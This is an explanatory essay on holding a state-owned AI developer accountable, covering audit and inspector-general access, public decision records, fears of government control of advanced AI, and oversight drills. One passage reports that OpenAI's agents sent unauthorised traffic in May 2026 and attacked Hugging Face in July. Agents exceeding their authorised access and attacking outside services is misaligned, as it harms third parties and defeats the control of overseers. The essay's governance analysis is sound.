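Information law would nearly always cover a division of a ministry, though such a division would also find it easiest to classify its files. An arm's-length company that sold its models commercially could be exempt in Norway. A holding company that sold shares to outside investors, as Temasek does, would gain their scrutiny, but in Britain the public might lose its right to request documents. The simplest solution is for the founding law to name the developer as a public body under information law, regardless of who later buys shares in it.

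### Who can read the secret file

Somebody outside the developer should be able to see the documents that the public can't. Auditors have done this well for secret work. In January 2020 Britain's National Audit Office reported publicly that three construction projects for the nuclear weapons programme were a combined £1.35 billion over budget and years late. Its staff had seen enough to explain why without revealing anything about warheads. But auditors understand budgets better than neural networks, and they tend to investigate after the money has been spent. An AI developer's auditor would need a few people who could interpret safety test results, and a right to be told when a test was failed.

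Inspectors general are American officials who work inside government departments, investigate waste and wrongdoing, and report to both the department's head and Congress. The law gives them wide access to files, including classified ones. The defense secretary can stop an investigation to protect national security, and the inspector general then has 30 days to tell Congress, which is longer than the three weeks in the release case. Inspectors general are also easy to remove. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the notice that the law requires. A judge later found this unlawful but did not reinstate them.

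Legislative committees that handle secrets can see a great deal but do little with it. After a 2003 briefing on a secret surveillance programme, Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate's intelligence committee, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he couldn't properly evaluate the programme because the rules prevented him from consulting his staff or a lawyer. A legislator shown a failed AI test without advisers would be in the same position. Committee members need technical advisers with security clearances who work for them and not for the developer.

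Oversight bodies also need control over when they publish. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee must send its reports to the prime minister before Parliament sees them. In October 2019, it sent Boris Johnson a report on Russian interference. He cleared it only after the December election, and it came out in July 2020.

Staff can start the process sooner, but the official route is slow. When an American intelligence employee reports an urgent concern, the inspector general has 14 days to decide whether it is credible, and the agency's head then has seven days to send it to Congress. Under the same rules at a state AI developer, a tester who complained on the day the model failed might not reach legislators until the day of the summit, three weeks later. A direct route to a security-cleared committee, open from the first day, would suit AI better.

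### A public record with secret contents

In *Who Can Say No?* (2026), Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a way to keep dangerous details secret without hiding who made a decision. Before acting on an important decision, a developer would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who made it, and whether anyone could still stop or reverse it. The developer would later add what happened. An independent supervisor would read the whole record. The public would read a summary that named the decision-maker and disclosed whether anyone had objected, without naming the objectors.

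The developer would have to give a reason and a time limit for anything it withheld from the summary. Governments could classify a record's contents but not its existence. Rosenbacke and colleagues would apply this rule to military and intelligence programmes too, and suggest that legislatures make it a condition of funding.

In the release case, a public entry might record that the minister approved the launch on the ninth day over a written objection, and that the details of the fault would stay secret for ten weeks. If the developer published the entry immediately, journalists and legislators would have 12 days before the summit to ask what the objection was. A minister might prefer the closed demonstration to avoid those questions.

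Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that recording a person's name makes them answerable but not fully accountable, because no consequences have to follow. They therefore propose that a serious failure should trigger a public review, which would judge the decision by what people knew when they made it. They also recognise that officials who face too much personal risk will choose whatever is easiest to defend. At an AI developer, that would often mean delay, which is fine when a test has failed but harmful if it keeps a useful medical model out of use for a year.

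Three of the paper's four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have an interest in the idea. Its bigger weakness is that a minister can still phone the chair and let the chair sign the record. The record also can't include what nobody has understood. In May 2026, engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from OpenAI's agents, but they didn't understand what it meant until an audit in July, the month the agents attacked Hugging Face. A record from May would probably have listed the traffic as a minor incident.

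### A government with the strongest models

All these checks depend on the government obeying its courts and leaving office when it loses an election. Some critics fear that owning an advanced AI developer would help a government defy the courts or stay in power after losing.

In an essay for the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, Adam Thierer warns that if the state owns part of an AI company, decisions about how its models work and what they may say become political. Officials could penalise people or ideas they dislike. The Trump administration has already used its special share in US Steel to keep an unprofitable plant in Illinois open, and Thierer expects officials with similar influence over an AI company to use it to shape content. He quotes the free speech campaigner Greg Lukianoff, who thinks a government monopoly on advanced AI could "dominate and distort the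 production of knowledge itself." Thierer instead favours competition between many private developers, with general taxes and regulations to deal with any harm.

The International Center for Law & Economics' *Don't Put the Government on the Cap Table* adds that future administrations would inherit the state's shares and the influence they carry. A government that owns an AI developer therefore has to trust its successors with it too.

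Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note its author describes as work in progress, warns that if one country alone controlled superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), its leader might be able to set up a world dictatorship. It tentatively favours a project run by a coalition of democracies, because each member would fear domination by the others and insist on safeguards.

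The United States would hold 52% of the votes and could win ordinary decisions alone. Decisions about deploying a model, releasing its weights or setting its basic values would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six of the nine founding countries. Each founder would have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders so that no government could take a working copy.

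Defenders of state ownership can use one of Thierer's own examples against his case. He criticises Brendan Carr, chair of the Federal Communications Commission, for threatening the licences of broadcasters whose coverage Carr disliked. Those broadcasters are private companies, so keeping AI in private hands wouldn't prevent political interference either. Private ownership can also concentrate power in a few unelected executives.

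That reply is only partly convincing, because a company doesn't command an army or a police force. The state can prosecute a company that breaks the law, but a state that misuses its own developer would have to prosecute itself. Ownership also makes pressure harder to resist, since a government department can't sue as Anthropic did. A government that wants to spy on its opponents normally needs thousands of people to help, but it would need far fewer if a model did the work, so there would be fewer people who might refuse or talk to a journalist.

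The scale of state ownership matters more than Thierer allows. A public developer like the one behind Apertus gives people another model to choose from, and anyone who distrusts it can use a different one. The danger grows if the government buys the other leading developers, bans them, or makes schools and hospitals use its own models. Forethought's author wants at least a temporary monopoly, because it would leave time to pause development for months at a critical point, but lists concentration of power as one of the main reasons to hesitate about the plan. The shared switches might not help much, because half the data centres would be in the United States, where a president determined to take control could send soldiers to guard them and engineers to disconnect the switches.

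A single country could still divide control. Its law could require two bodies, appointed by different authorities, to both approve any use of the developer's models by the police or intelligence services and any change to how the models handle political subjects. The developer could publish the instructions it gives its models on those subjects, so that outsiders could compare them with the models' answers. An arm's-length company could accept such a rule fairly easily. Under ministry control, the minister would give up much of the power that this arrangement is meant to provide.

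### Testing the chain before a real failure

Researchers could use a survey experiment to test whom people blame. Several thousand people would read about the bank thefts, with the developer run by a ministry, an arm's-length company or a holding company, depending on the account. Half the accounts of each model would include a public record showing that the minister had overruled an objection. If readers who saw the record blamed the minister equally under all three models, publishing such records would remove much of the political advantage of having a board to take the blame. If they still blamed the board, a government that kept the developer at a distance from ministers would need other ways to hold them accountable for interfering.

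The flow of information needs a test inside the developer. Once a year, on a date unknown to managers, the outside auditor could plant a realistic failed test in the developer's systems, with a few trusted people ready to stop the exercise if it threatened to disrupt real work. The auditor would record when the head of safety, the board, the regulator and the legislative committee each heard about it, and how much the description had softened by then. Several countries could run the same drill under different governance models and publish the delays. Legislators would at least have time to act if the news reached them within a week, in a form the testers would still recognise. The drill could not show whether anyone would lose their job over a failure, because that would take a real one.
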